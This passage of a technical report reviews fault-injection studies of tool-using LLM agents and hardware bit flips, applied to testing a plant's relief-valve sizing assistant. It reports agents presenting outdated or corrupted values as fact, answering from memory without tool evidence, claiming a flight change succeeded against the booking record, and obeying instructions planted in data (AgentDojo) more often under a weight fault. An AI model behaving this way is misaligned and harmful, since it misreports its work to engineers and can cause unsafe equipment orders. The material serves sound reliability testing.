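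4. Run the task with the injector installed but changing nothing.
5. Run the same task with the same model, documents and settings, and switch the fault on.
6. Check in the log that the wrong value reached the model.
7. Compare the two runs, then repeat with other vessels and seeds.

Step 4 is necessary because assistants also make errors when there is no fault. If the assistant sizes 90 valves out of 100 correctly in clean runs, and the fault causes it to size 36 of those 90 incorrectly, the loss due to the fault is 36/90, or 40 per cent. The calculation excludes the other ten valves because the assistant got them wrong without the fault.

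Step 6 is easy to skip. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), a test of four kinds of tool fault, a scheduled timeout occurred in 99 per cent of its trials, but a scheduled missing tool had an effect in only 71 per cent, because in the rest the agent never called the tool. Even if every run that called the missing tool failed, a tester who skipped this step would report a failure rate of only 71 per cent.

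The schedule also affects how hard a test is. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a test that applies a fault probability λ to each tool step, so longer tasks tend to have more faults. With λ = 0.2 and independent draws, a task with one call has a 20 per cent chance of at least one fault, and a task with five calls has a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>). The test uses the same seeds for every system it compares, so that no system gets easier faults by luck.

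Matched runs can still differ for reasons other than the fault. For example, a search might return different results an hour later. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, deal with this by recording every tool response in the clean run. In the faulted run, their software replays these responses with exactly one changed. Any call that the agent did not make in the clean run goes to the real tool. The first difference between the two runs therefore comes from the changed response. When they repeated 36 of their scenarios with the same recordings, every scenario had the same pass or fail result as before.

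Their method does not fully reproduce the effect of an outdated document, because it changes only one response. An agent that asks again in different words may get the current figure, whereas a superseded data sheet stays in the index and comes back every time.

### A fault profile from public bug reports

Testers need some basis for deciding which faults to inject. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, used public bug reports. They gathered issue and code-change threads from 1,774 open-source repositories of tools for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to tools. They kept 57,240 threads after filtering and had GPT-4o label each with a type of failure and how long it lasted. To check the labels, two researchers labelled 117 of the threads by hand, and agreement was high.

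Most threads described no failure. The 13,824 that described a failure of clear type and duration gave this profile:

| Fault | What the injector does | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | Returns an error message in place of the result | 71.2% |
| Incorrect output | Replaces about a third of the words with random values of the same type | 13.7% |
| Silent drop | Never replies | 8.2% |
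| Invalid output | Returns the wrong type of data, such as a number in place of text | 4.0% |
| Delayed response | Waits 30 seconds before replying | 1.5% |
| Minor mistake | Changes a character in about 8% of the words | 1.4% |

These figures are shares of reported failures, not rates of failure in use. They lean heavily towards permanent faults, because people seldom file a bug report about a fault that has already gone away. Permanent faults made up 91.3 per cent of the profile. Transient faults made up only 0.75 per cent, a far smaller share than among the Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied.

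Iannillo and colleagues then ran 25 tasks, such as converting units or looking up national parks, on two open-weight OpenAI models, one with about 20 billion parameters (20B) and the other with about 120 billion (120B). They used three agent frameworks, the programs that pass requests and results between a model and its tools. They ran each combination with no injector, an idle injector and an active injector, using three seeds for each, for a total of 25 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 runs. Another language model scored the answers out of 10.

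The average score for task completion fell by 60 per cent, from 8.08 with the injector idle to 3.23 with faults. Runs that never finished scored zero, but they account for little of the fall, since the average still fell by 57 per cent among runs that finished both with and without faults.

That figure sounds worse than it is. The injector usually drew one fault at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then affected every later call to every tool. In about two-thirds of draws, the agent could get only error messages for the rest of the run, so no model could have done most of the tasks properly. The scoring also penalised safe behaviour. One agent scored zero on every measure after it reported that it couldn't reach its map-search tool and offered to try something else, which would be a good answer from a relief-valve assistant.

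The larger model did not cope better with faults. Under faults, the 120B model completed 91.1 per cent of its tasks and the 20B model completed 95.6 per cent. About half of this 4.4-point difference was already there without faults, and its 95 per cent interval, from −0.2 to 9.3, includes zero. When the 120B model finished a task, its answers scored slightly higher. Iannillo and colleagues also compared how much of its fault-free score each model kept. They found almost no difference, but the interval ran from 39 percentage points worse for the larger model to 37 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful benefit from size.

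The choice of framework may matter more. After a failed call, agents in one framework usually tried a different tool, while agents in the other two more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer. The evidence for a difference in scores is borderline, and agents in some frameworks made more tool calls and so encountered more faults. The researchers examined reasoning recorded by one framework and found no run in which the agent correctly distinguished a permanent fault from a temporary one; one agent called the same broken tool 12 times in a row.

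Some runs scored well without using the tools. Iannillo and colleagues use the term *tool bypass* for giving a plausible answer without tool evidence. In one run, the 120B model did every unit conversion from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task but 1.2 for using tools appropriately. Tool bypass occurred in 27 of 450 runs under faults and 21 of 450 with the injector idle, so faults mostly reveal it rather than cause it. For the relief-valve assistant, tool bypass would mean a draft with a flow that didn't come from the calculation tool. If the flow happened to be right, a test that checked only the final number would pass it.

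Bypass also distorts the average. No fault reached the agent in 55 of the faulted runs. In 29 of those, this was because the agent called no tool. When all 55 runs are excluded, the fall in score is 67 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

Both models are old and come from the same family. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about those types. Random replacement words also imitate an old data sheet poorly, because every sentence in an old data sheet makes sense.

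### Faults that announce themselves

Agents do much better when a fault is visible and trying again can work. Gupta's ReliabilityBench contains five tasks each in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. A program checks the final state, for example whether the right passenger holds the booking. Gupta tested each type of fault separately in 80 runs. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial responses, 77 with a mixture of faults and 75 with rate limits, where a service refuses requests that come too fast. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most damage, but the best and worst results are only four runs apart.

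In the main experiment, faults and reworded requests together cut the success rate of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 96.9 to 84.0 per cent. A simple agent that alternates between reasoning and tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 faults, while one that also reviews its own mistakes recovered from 35 of 52. Gupta suggests that the extra reflection makes faults worse, though the difference could be due to chance. Both models tested, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

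*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports tests of 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. The testers injected service, login and tool-call faults with a probability of 0.2. Most models scored close to the maximum for fault robustness, meaning they were nearly as accurate with faults as without. Many of them had more trouble with reworded instructions.

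This result is consistent with the 60 per cent fall because the two experiments tested different faults. An agent can retry after an occasional error or take another route, but neither is possible once all its tools have permanently failed. For the plant, the reassuring result applies to a calculation tool that occasionally times out, but not to the old data sheet, which produces no error to prompt a retry.

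### Wrong values that look right

Mazumder and Lia tested five agent set-ups on 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. An agent passed if it handled the fault honestly, for instance by reporting a timeout instead of inventing a result. They also tried automatic retries on the weakest model, Llama 3.3. The table compares timeouts with the four faults that return bad data without an error.

| Fault | Average passes out of 10, all agents | Llama without retries | Llama with retries |
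|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 8.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Out-of-date value | 5.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Two values that conflict | 5.2 | 6 | 7 |
| Answer to a different question | 4.6 | 3 | 2 |
| Empty result | 4.2 | 1 | 2 |

Retrying fixed the timeouts but not the old data. In one scenario, the agents had to find India's most recent population figure, and the injector supplied the 2011 census figure with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current. The exact numbers are rough because each fault had ten scenarios and most of the bad-data ones were written for this test, but the gap between timeouts and bad data is large.

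*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports similar results from a larger sample of 2,100 faulted runs with four agents. The agents recovered correctly in 19 to 68 per cent of runs and stated a wrong answer as fact in 6 to 26 per cent. The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents given partial data stated wrong answers as fact in up to 38 per cent of runs, while those refused access outright tended to admit failure.

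In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the tests closest to the relief-valve problem. They corrupted three kinds of tool result for 14 models: web searches, summaries from another language model, and calculations. They planted plausible wrong answers in the search results, some of which had once been correct, like the figures in an old data sheet. In the calculation results, they scaled every number and sometimes reversed its sign.

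| Tool | Models repeated the wrong content | Same, when the model could answer correctly without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Summary by another model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Calculation, wrong by 1–100% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Models repeated absurd errors less often. When the search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the chancellor of Germany, models repeated it 12.6 per cent of the time.

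Yang and colleagues also ran the search test on four stronger models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. All four repeated the wrong answer in roughly half of cases. They repeated it 33 to 40 per cent of the time even on questions they had answered correctly without searching. Using a stronger model has not been enough to remove the problem, though newer models may do better.

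Across searches and calculations, only 4.2 per cent of the final answers that repeated a wrong value included a warning. Some models had clearly detected a conflict, but an engineer who saw only the finished draft would not know that. In calculation runs where two Qwen models gave the wrong result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict at least 87 per cent of the time and contained the correct value at least 64 per cent of the time.

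Six models were tested on the two steps the assistant performs, looking up a number and then calculating with it. When both results were corrupt, their accuracy fell from above 98 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent. Models repeated a wrong calculation 40.2 per cent of the time when it came from a tool, but only 1.8 per cent when the same output came from the user. A tester who pastes a wrong flow into the chat window could therefore mistake an unsafe assistant for a safe one.

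Instructions help a little. When Yang and colleagues told models to check suspicious results with further tool calls, the rate at which models repeated wrong calculations fell from 40.2 to 30.4 per cent, and the rate for wrong search answers fell from 75.4 to 70.0 per cent. Accuracy with sound tools hardly changed. Labelling search results as unreliable had a similarly small effect. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, a separate monitoring program did somewhat better. It checked answers against the tool outputs and prompted the agent to correct itself, and confident wrong answers fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent of runs. Such a check would not catch the old latent heat value, because the draft agrees with the tool output.

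### Faulty messages between agents

If the plant divides the work among several agents, messages between them can go missing or arrive incomplete. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, injected such faults into requests for work, results returned by tools, and evidence passed on for a decision. They tested three smaller models and three ways of organising the agents on 100 tasks, including online shopping, software repair and office work.

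In the *sequential* workflow, a worker agent passes its evidence to a verifier, which passes it to a deciding agent. In the *hierarchical* workflow, the worker reports to a supervisor. The *flat* workflow keeps the sequential route and adds a direct one from the worker to the deciding agent.

In the main experiment, 15,882 of 16,200 scheduled faults reached their target, and 80.2 per cent of those runs failed. The flat workflow succeeded in 53.0 per cent of faulted runs, but the sequential one succeeded in only 3.3 per cent and the hierarchical one in 3.2 per cent.

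The extra route explains most of this. When the injector dropped the evidence message, the flat workflow's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the others', because a second copy had already gone by the direct route. When the fault came earlier, before the worker had any evidence to send, the advantage was less than one point. An engineer could have predicted both results from a fault tree, because a fault in the handoff blocks only one route, while an earlier fault affects both. On a common set of faulted tasks, switching to the flat workflow rescued 19 to 27 per cent of failed runs, while switching models rescued at most 4.5 per cent.

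Zhou and colleagues also counted silent failures, in which the work carried on with no immediate sign of trouble and then failed. These made up 20.7 per cent of the 8,335 failures with complete records. The rate depended on what had gone wrong with the message:

| Fault | Failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message sent again | 10.0% |
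| Request for work lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or too late | 0% |

In one run, the verifier accepted a message that arrived without three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but the run counted as a failure because the answer lacked the support the task required. This strict rule, similar to the one in AI-FMEA, raises the failure rate.

Asking for the evidence again repaired many of these runs, as long as the new copy came from a sound source. In a follow-up test, checking the evidence and fetching it again repaired all 18 sequential runs when the fault affected only the first handoff, but none when the fault also affected the replacement.

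### Whether the assistant could have known

The same fault and the same wrong number can call for different repairs, depending on which documents the assistant saw. Suppose a test finds that the assistant uses an outdated value for latent heat in 80 per cent of drafts. If it saw only the old data sheet, a careful human might have made the same mistake. But if the current sheet was on the next page, the assistant ignored it.

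He, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *SSCBench* that most fault-injection tests group together false claims an agent makes before seeing contrary evidence and those it makes after. Their main example is an airline agent that tries to change a customer's flight. The injector blocks the change but returns "success". In one run, the agent tells the customer that the flight has changed and only then checks the booking, which is unchanged. In another, it checks first, sees the unchanged booking, and still tells the customer that the flight has changed.

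To separate these cases, He and colleagues record two moments in each run. T<sub>E</sub> is when the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the fault, and T<sub>S</sub> is when it first uses the affected fact. The evidence is *early* if T<sub>E</sub> comes before T<sub>S</sub>, *late* if it comes after, and *absent* if it never comes. It has to come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty one, concern the same item in the same state, be untouched by the fault, and be enough to contradict the false claim given what the agent already knows. A newer data sheet for a different vessel would not count. Neither would the model's own memory of a solvent's properties, because the evidence has to arrive during the task. (Yang and colleagues tested memory instead, by checking what each model could answer without tools.)

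They accepted a test case only if the agent had some permitted way of getting the evidence in time. Then they ran 120 such cases on five models, for 1,191 faulted runs in all. For the blocked flight change, the first run of each case came out like this:

| Model | Early evidence | Late evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 0 | 0 |
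| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 6 | 20 |

The agents relied on the false "success" in 101 of these 141 runs, or 72 per cent. In 57 of the 101, they never saw the real booking, and in 27 they saw it too late. In another 57 runs, the agents saw evidence against the message early enough, and they still relied on the message in 17 of them, or 30 per cent. The 72 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects a failure to look at the booking in time, and is not the rate at which agents trust a false confirmation despite contrary evidence.

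DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra relied on the fault every time. V4 Pro never received a timely contradiction, so the test doesn't show how it responds to one. GPT-5.6 Luna always checked the booking first and relied on the fault once.

The tools' wording also affected whether an agent looked. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking again, the number of runs with early evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number that relied on the fault rose from 76 to all 115. A plant could probably change the tools' wording more easily than it could change the model.

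However, models sometimes ignore evidence they have been given. In another test, the injector moved the date of a return flight earlier, so that it clashed with the outbound flight in the same record. The agents received both dates together in all 149 runs, and always used the wrong return date. The equivalent for the relief-valve assistant would be a data sheet with the old solvent's name at the top.

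He and colleagues also separate three things that testers often call recovery. *Prevention* means the agent never relies on the fault, *revision* means it later stops believing it, and *repair* means somebody undoes the consequences. In the blocked flight change, 26 of the 27 agents that saw the evidence late had revised their view by the end. Of the 17 that saw it early and still relied on the fault, 14 kept believing it. If an assistant corrects itself after the engineer has signed, it has revised its view, but the plant may still have ordered the wrong valve.

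They therefore advise testers to work out when the evidence arrived in every run, give the number of runs behind each claim, and report prevention separately from revision. They also warn against leaving the analysis to another language model. The best automatic method they tried on the full set of hand-labelled runs was right only about half the time when identifying the exact step at which an agent first relied on the fault.

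### A test plan for the relief-valve assistant

The two faults that deserve priority at the plant are a superseded document and a correctly formatted but wrong value from the calculation tool. The team can make both faults give the same wrong flow for the solvent fire by using the old solvent's sheet as the superseded document and the 0.75 injector to produce the wrong value.

| Condition | What the team changes | Evidence against the wrong number | What should stop it |
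|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing, with the injector idle | None needed | Nothing |
| Old sheet alone | The test index holds the old sheet and not the new one | A current drawing that names the new solvent, if the assistant looks it up | The model or the engineer |
| Both sheets | Every relevant query returns the old and new sheets together | The new sheet, before any calculation | The model |
| Wrong flow, every call | The injector lowers every flow by a quarter | The inputs, since 1,200 / 300 = 4 | The checker |
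| Wrong flow, first call | The injector lowers the first flow only | The inputs, or a second call | The model or the checker |

The checker should catch both wrong flows, but not the old sheet. If a wrong flow gets through, the team has found a latent fault in the checker.

The team needs about 50 vessels with hand calculations. A fire should be the worst event for each vessel, or a larger flow from a blocked outlet could hide the error. The old sheet has to stay in the test index throughout a run, and the wrong flow has to arrive through the real tool connection. With three runs of each case, the plan requires 50 × 5 × 3 = 750 drafts. The three runs for a vessel share the same documents, so the team should count results by vessel, not as 150 independent trials.

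For each run, the team records:

- whether the fault reached the model
- when contrary evidence first appeared, if it did
- whether the draft used the wrong number, and whether it included a warning
- whether the flow in the draft came from the calculation tool
- what the checker did

A draft that stops and explains why counts as a pass, and so does a missing draft. Failures should be counted separately depending on whether the current drawing had appeared before the assistant used the old value. If the assistant uses the old latent heat for 40 of the 50 vessels, and the current drawing had appeared beforehand in 5 of those cases, only those 5 suggest that the model disregards what it reads. The other 35 call for a better index or an instruction to look up the drawing.

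The team should test the engineers' review separately. For each of the 50 vessels, it can take one draft based on an old sheet and mix it into three months of ordinary work. At 20 drafts a day, about one draft in 24 would be a test, few enough that reviewers won't expect every draft to be bad. Reviewers should know that a test is under way but not which drafts belong to it. The purchasing system must block every test draft, even if an engineer signs it.

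If the engineers sign none of the 50, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/50, or 6 per cent. If old sheets affect 0.2 per cent of tasks, as in the fault tree, a wrong signed size would result from them in at most 0.00012 of tasks. If the engineers sign 30 of the 50, the estimate is 0.0012, ten times that limit. The team still has to get the 0.2 per cent from the plant's own records.

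After making a change, the team should repeat the same faults, add vessels that nobody used while designing the change, and rerun the clean cases. Passing the original fault shows only that the change handles that fault. The clean cases matter because making an assistant more suspicious can make it less accurate when its tools work correctly. When Yang and colleagues told models to compare search results with their own knowledge, the models repeated fewer wrong answers, but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94.2 to 90.9 per cent.

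## Hardware faults and corrupted model weights

Bad data from a tool can make a sound model go wrong, but the model itself can also be damaged. A language model consists of billions of stored numbers, and it performs billions of multiplications and additions to write each word. If a memory cell flips from 0 to 1, or a worn circuit returns a wrong product, the computation continues with the wrong number. When no alarm or error message follows, engineers call this silent data corruption. Meta (2025) traces many such errors to defects in the silicon and reports that they can go unnoticed for long periods.

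### What one flipped bit does

Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent e, and seven hold the fraction m, which runs from 0 to 127. Apart from a few special codes, the value is

x = (−1)<sup>s</sup> × 2<sup>e−127</sup> × (1 + m/128).

For a weight of 0.5, s is 0, e is 126 and m is 0. The table shows what happens when one of its bits flips.

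| Bit that flips | Sign, exponent, fraction | New value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 01111110 0000000 | 0.5 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0 01111110 0000001 | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0 01111110 1000000 | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | 1 01111110 0000000 | −0.5 |
| Highest exponent bit | 0 11111110 0000000 | 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> |

The change to 0.504 has almost no effect, because each intermediate value in the model is a sum of thousands of products and only one of them is wrong, by less than 1 per cent. The change to 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup> ruins the sum by making one product far larger than all the others combined. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example and shows that a single flip in the fraction cannot change a weight by more than half.

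The direction of the flip matters too. Most weights are smaller than 2, so their highest exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 usually produces an enormous number. A weight of 4 has a 1 in that bit, so the same fault shrinks it almost to zero, and the error is no bigger than the original weight.

A random flip has a 1 in 16 chance of hitting that bit, so a model may still work after a few flips but almost certainly won't after a hundred. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion weights, and tested it on multiple-choice science questions. Its accuracy dropped noticeably at one flip per 10 billion bits, or about 13 flips among the weights, and fell to the level of random guessing at one flip per billion bits, or about 128 flips.

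Operators sometimes compress weights into 8-bit or 4-bit integers, which have no exponent. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that compressed versions of one model kept nearly all their accuracy after two bits of a weight flipped.

### What error-correcting memory lets through

Most language models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and GPU memory usually has an error-correcting code (ECC). When the hardware writes a block of data, it also writes a few check bits calculated from that data. It recalculates them when it reads the block back and compares the two sets. In the common version of ECC, a single flipped bit produces a mismatch that identifies the bit, and the hardware flips it back. Two flipped bits produce a mismatch that shows there is an error but not where it is, so the hardware reports an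 uncorrectable error. Three flipped bits can produce the same mismatch as a single flip somewhere else, so the hardware may change a correct bit and report nothing wrong.

Several bits can flip together. Ko and colleagues describe a type of GPU memory in which one defective driver circuit can corrupt 32 bits at once, twice as many as the memory's internal code can repair. They also cite Meta's 54-day training run for the Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times, about once every 18 hours. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports ten double-bit errors on the H100 GPUs of one research computer. Errors like these are expensive, but the ECC reported them as intended.

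ECC can't detect calculation errors because it checks only whether stored data have changed. If a circuit multiplies 3 by 4 and gets 13, the memory will store and return 13. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (Yamamoto and Matsuura, 2026) also reports that some cloud providers leave ECC off by default because it uses memory and slows the GPU.

### How often silent corruption happens

The best measurement of silent corruption comes from ByteDance. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, monitored the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours, using software that checked selected calculations as they ran. They found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a job using 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

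In one incident, a single bit flipped in memory, and the error-correcting code (ECC) that should have corrected it did not trigger. Such memory errors are probably a rare cause of corruption. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs at the same company and ruled out memory as the source of the corruption. The number of ECC errors on a GPU did not correlate with how often it corrupted data.

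Other companies' figures are of a similar order. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions of the Llama 3 run to silent corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training its Gemini models. Meta's six made up 1.4 per cent of its unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). That works out at one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, but the rate is not directly comparable with ByteDance's because Meta counted only interruptions, and most of the ByteDance incidents did not interrupt training.

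Defective GPUs are hard to find because they make mistakes only under certain conditions. The vendor's diagnostic tests took hours on eight machines with known faults and identified two of them. This was a hard test, because all eight had passed stress tests before entering service. Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic tests miss more than 60 per cent of defective GPUs. When they replayed the work that had exposed each fault, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Defects also develop with age, and about 40 per cent appeared around a year after installation. Lei and colleagues call the faults they found permanent because they recur on the same GPU, but these faults are intermittent in the terms used for the assistant's fault list.

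Corruption during training can persist in the finished model, and it will then be in every copy. *TrainSDC* (2026) points out that a wrong value can reach the weight updates while the loss, the error score that engineers watch during training, looks normal. Zheng and colleagues tested this by altering a tenth of the values in a training run by 1 or 10 per cent. At first, the loss differed from that of an unaltered run by less than 5 per cent.

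For a single plant, the average rate is low. A server with eight GPUs runs for about 70,000 GPU-hours a year, so at ByteDance's rate it would have one incident in 28 years. If old data sheets affect 0.2 per cent of tasks and the plant makes 20 requests a day, they would affect one task every 25 days on average. But these studies measured GPUs used for training, and the rate for GPUs that answer requests may differ. The faults are also concentrated in a few defective GPUs, so most plants will never have their requests sent to one, but an unlucky plant could receive wrong answers for months.

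### How the damage spreads through a model

A damaged weight usually does more harm than a single wrong calculation. Sun and colleagues ran over 13 million fault-injection trials and traced examples of both. The model holds its intermediate results in tables, with one row for each token and many columns of values. It uses the same weight for every token, so a damaged weight corrupts a whole column. The next layer mixes the columns together, which makes the entire table wrong. A single wrong calculation corrupts one entry in a row, and the error then spreads along that row. The model regularly rescales its values to a standard range, which often removes the error before it reaches other rows.

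Performance fell by 2.28 per cent on average across the tests. The largest fall, 13.09 per cent, occurred when a Qwen model with a damaged weight solved school mathematics problems. Larger models in the same family, up to 32 billion weights, were no more resistant to damage than smaller ones.

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in three models on 13 sets of tasks to find where in the model a fault does most harm. These models process text in a series of about 30 blocks, and faults in the last three or four did the most damage because fewer blocks remained to dilute the error. The difference was small, though: for Microsoft's Phi model on science questions, accuracy was about 80 per cent with a fault in the last three blocks and 81 to 82 per cent with a fault in an earlier one.

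The choice of bit had a much larger effect. On yes-or-no questions, Phi scored 62.8 per cent when the highest exponent bit flipped and over 80 per cent when any other bit flipped.

The effect of a fault can also depend on when it occurs. In one mathematics problem, wrong calculations at most points in the answer made no difference, but at two points they reduced accuracy by up to 10 per cent. Huang and colleagues think these are points where the model writes something the rest of the answer depends on, such as a number used in later calculations. In a relief-valve draft, the latent heat would be such a number.

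When a fault changes the answer, the answer is often still readable. In most of the conditions that Sun and colleagues tested on mathematics problems, most wrong answers were fluent but contained a mistake, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They counted every incorrect answer, so this group probably includes some mistakes the model would have made anyway. Flips in the fraction bits never produced gibberish. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, saw a similar pattern as they flipped more bits. A few flips mostly led to coherent answers with faulty reasoning. With more flips, the models also mixed languages or stopped early, and eventually they produced nonsense, so the smallest faults are the hardest to notice.

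Damage to stored context can be even harder to recognise. Many servers process the standing instructions that begin every request only once and store the result, so one damaged value there can affect every later request that uses it. When Yamamoto and Matsuura flipped bits in such a store, only 0.5 per cent of correct trivia answers changed, but 59 per cent of the changed answers were wrong. In programming tasks, 13 per cent of correct answers changed, and only 2.3 per cent of those became wrong.

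On trivia, the fault caused extra errors only on the 11 per cent of questions that the undamaged model sometimes got wrong. Engineers at a plant with this fault would see a few more of the mistakes they already knew about, and would naturally blame the model rather than the fault.

### Agents that run on a damaged model

An agent can sometimes recover from a bad output because it sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues tested this in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026). They ran 218 tasks a total of 6,814 times, and more than 4,300 of those runs had a fault. In each faulted run, they flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight. The fault lasted for the whole run, while the tools and the rest of the software worked normally.

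The experiments used three sets of tasks. In HomeBench, the model controls household devices. AgentDojo tests whether agents doing ordinary office tasks obey instructions planted in the data they read. Agentic Misalignment puts the model in situations where it could choose a harmful action.

Standard ECC can't correct two flipped bits, but it should detect them and raise an alarm. The results therefore apply to machines whose ECC is off or not working, or to larger errors that ECC fails to detect.

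| | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B | Granite4.1-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless repetition of one token | 11.3% | 1.3% | 4.8% |
| Recovery from repetition | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Malformed tool calls | 11.0% | 61.4% | 2.3% |
| Recovery from malformed calls | 24.4% | 25.9% | 3.3% |
| Planted instructions obeyed, without and with faults | 32.7%, 32.5% | 2.6%, 3.0% | 51.3%, 49.7% |
| Harmful actions, without and with faults | 33.3%, 42.2% | 5.6%, 3.4% | 5.6%, 4.5% |

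Agents recovered from between 3.3 and 25.9 per cent of malformed tool calls. Some detected that the intended change had not happened and sent a corrected call. Others compared the failed call with the tool's specification and rewrote it. No agent recovered after repeating one token up to the length limit, partly because AgentDojo ends a run when a turn contains no valid action. These repetitions made up 96 per cent of the extra text that faults caused the models to generate.

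It is unclear how common the malformed calls were. The paper's text gives 2.3 to 61.4 per cent as a share of all tool calls, but its table gives the same figures as a share of faulted runs. The table's version is hard to reconcile with Qwen3.8's reported completion rate of 57.0 per cent. If 61.4 per cent of its runs had a malformed call and agents completed only 25.9 per cent of such runs, its overall completion rate would be 54.5 per cent even if every other run succeeded. The 61.4 and 57.0 per cent figures may come from different sets of runs, but until that is settled, 61.4 per cent is a poor basis for estimating risk.

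Most faults had little effect on accuracy. On HomeBench, Qwen3.6 gave exactly the right commands in 75.6 per cent of runs without faults and 71.4 per cent with them. This is expected, because two random flips in a 16-bit weight leave the highest exponent bit unchanged seven times out of eight.

Some outputs were wrong despite being fluent and correctly formatted. In one example the agent misinterpreted a number, and in another it changed a payment without good reason. Rubey and colleagues did not measure how common such errors were. For a relief valve, these errors matter more than the repetitions, because nobody would mistake repeated text for a draft.

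The average effect on planted instructions was also small, at no more than 1.6 percentage points for any model, but individual faults can have a much larger effect. Rubey and colleagues took one fault that had caused Qwen3.6 to follow a planted instruction and ran the damaged model on all the AgentDojo tasks. The success rate of planted instructions rose from 31 to 43 per cent overall, and from 57 to 92 per cent in tasks set in the messaging program Slack. The damaged model completed 58 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56 per cent for the undamaged model, so a test of ordinary performance would not have detected the fault.

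They chose this fault because it had already caused such a failure, so the result proves that a dangerous fault of this kind can exist but does not show how often one occurs.

The evidence on harmful actions is weaker. Faults made them more common in Qwen3.6 and less common in the other two models. The fault-free rates are all multiples of 1/18, so they may come from as few as 18 runs each. If so, a single run would change a rate by 5.6 percentage points. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effects of faults from ordinary variation.

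### Checking more than the form of a draft

If the relief-valve assistant ran on a damaged model, simple checks would stop the obvious failures, but stopping the less obvious ones would require checking the content of its output or limiting what it may do.

| What the damaged model does | Example | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats one token | The draft is 50 pages of "valve valve valve" | A length limit, or a glance from the engineer |
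| Sends a malformed call | The latent heat is missing | The calculation tool, which rejects the call |
| Sends a valid call with a wrong number | The sheet gives 300 kilojoules per kilogram and the model sends 400 | A comparison with the data sheet |
| Obeys a planted instruction | It places an order because a supplier's document tells it to | A purchasing system that requires the engineer's signature |

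The draft in the third row is well formed and its arithmetic is correct, so the automatic checker would pass it, just as it passed the same figure from the old data sheet. The checker has to read the latent heat directly from the data sheet to catch the error.

A second copy of the model helps more against hardware faults than against training defects, which every copy shares. A flipped bit or worn circuit affects only one machine, so a copy on different hardware is unlikely to make the same mistake. Repeating the request on the same server is a weaker check because the damaged weight is still there.

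Yamamoto and Matsuura recommend checking the stored data instead of looking for odd outputs. For weights, the operator can calculate a checksum, a short number derived from all of them, and compare it with the checksum of the approved model. This would reveal a flipped bit in a weight. It would miss a circuit that multiplies wrongly, because the weights would be intact, and corruption from training, because it was already there when the developer released the model. A plant that rents its assistant has to rely on the provider for such checks, but the plant can itself compare the numbers in each draft with the data sheets.

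## Detecting a fault and reaching a safe state

Finding a mismatch between a draft and its data sheet helps only if it leads to a response. Engineers plan for faults in five steps: detect the fault, contain it, move to a safe state, recover by repairing the cause, and requalify the system before anyone relies on it again.

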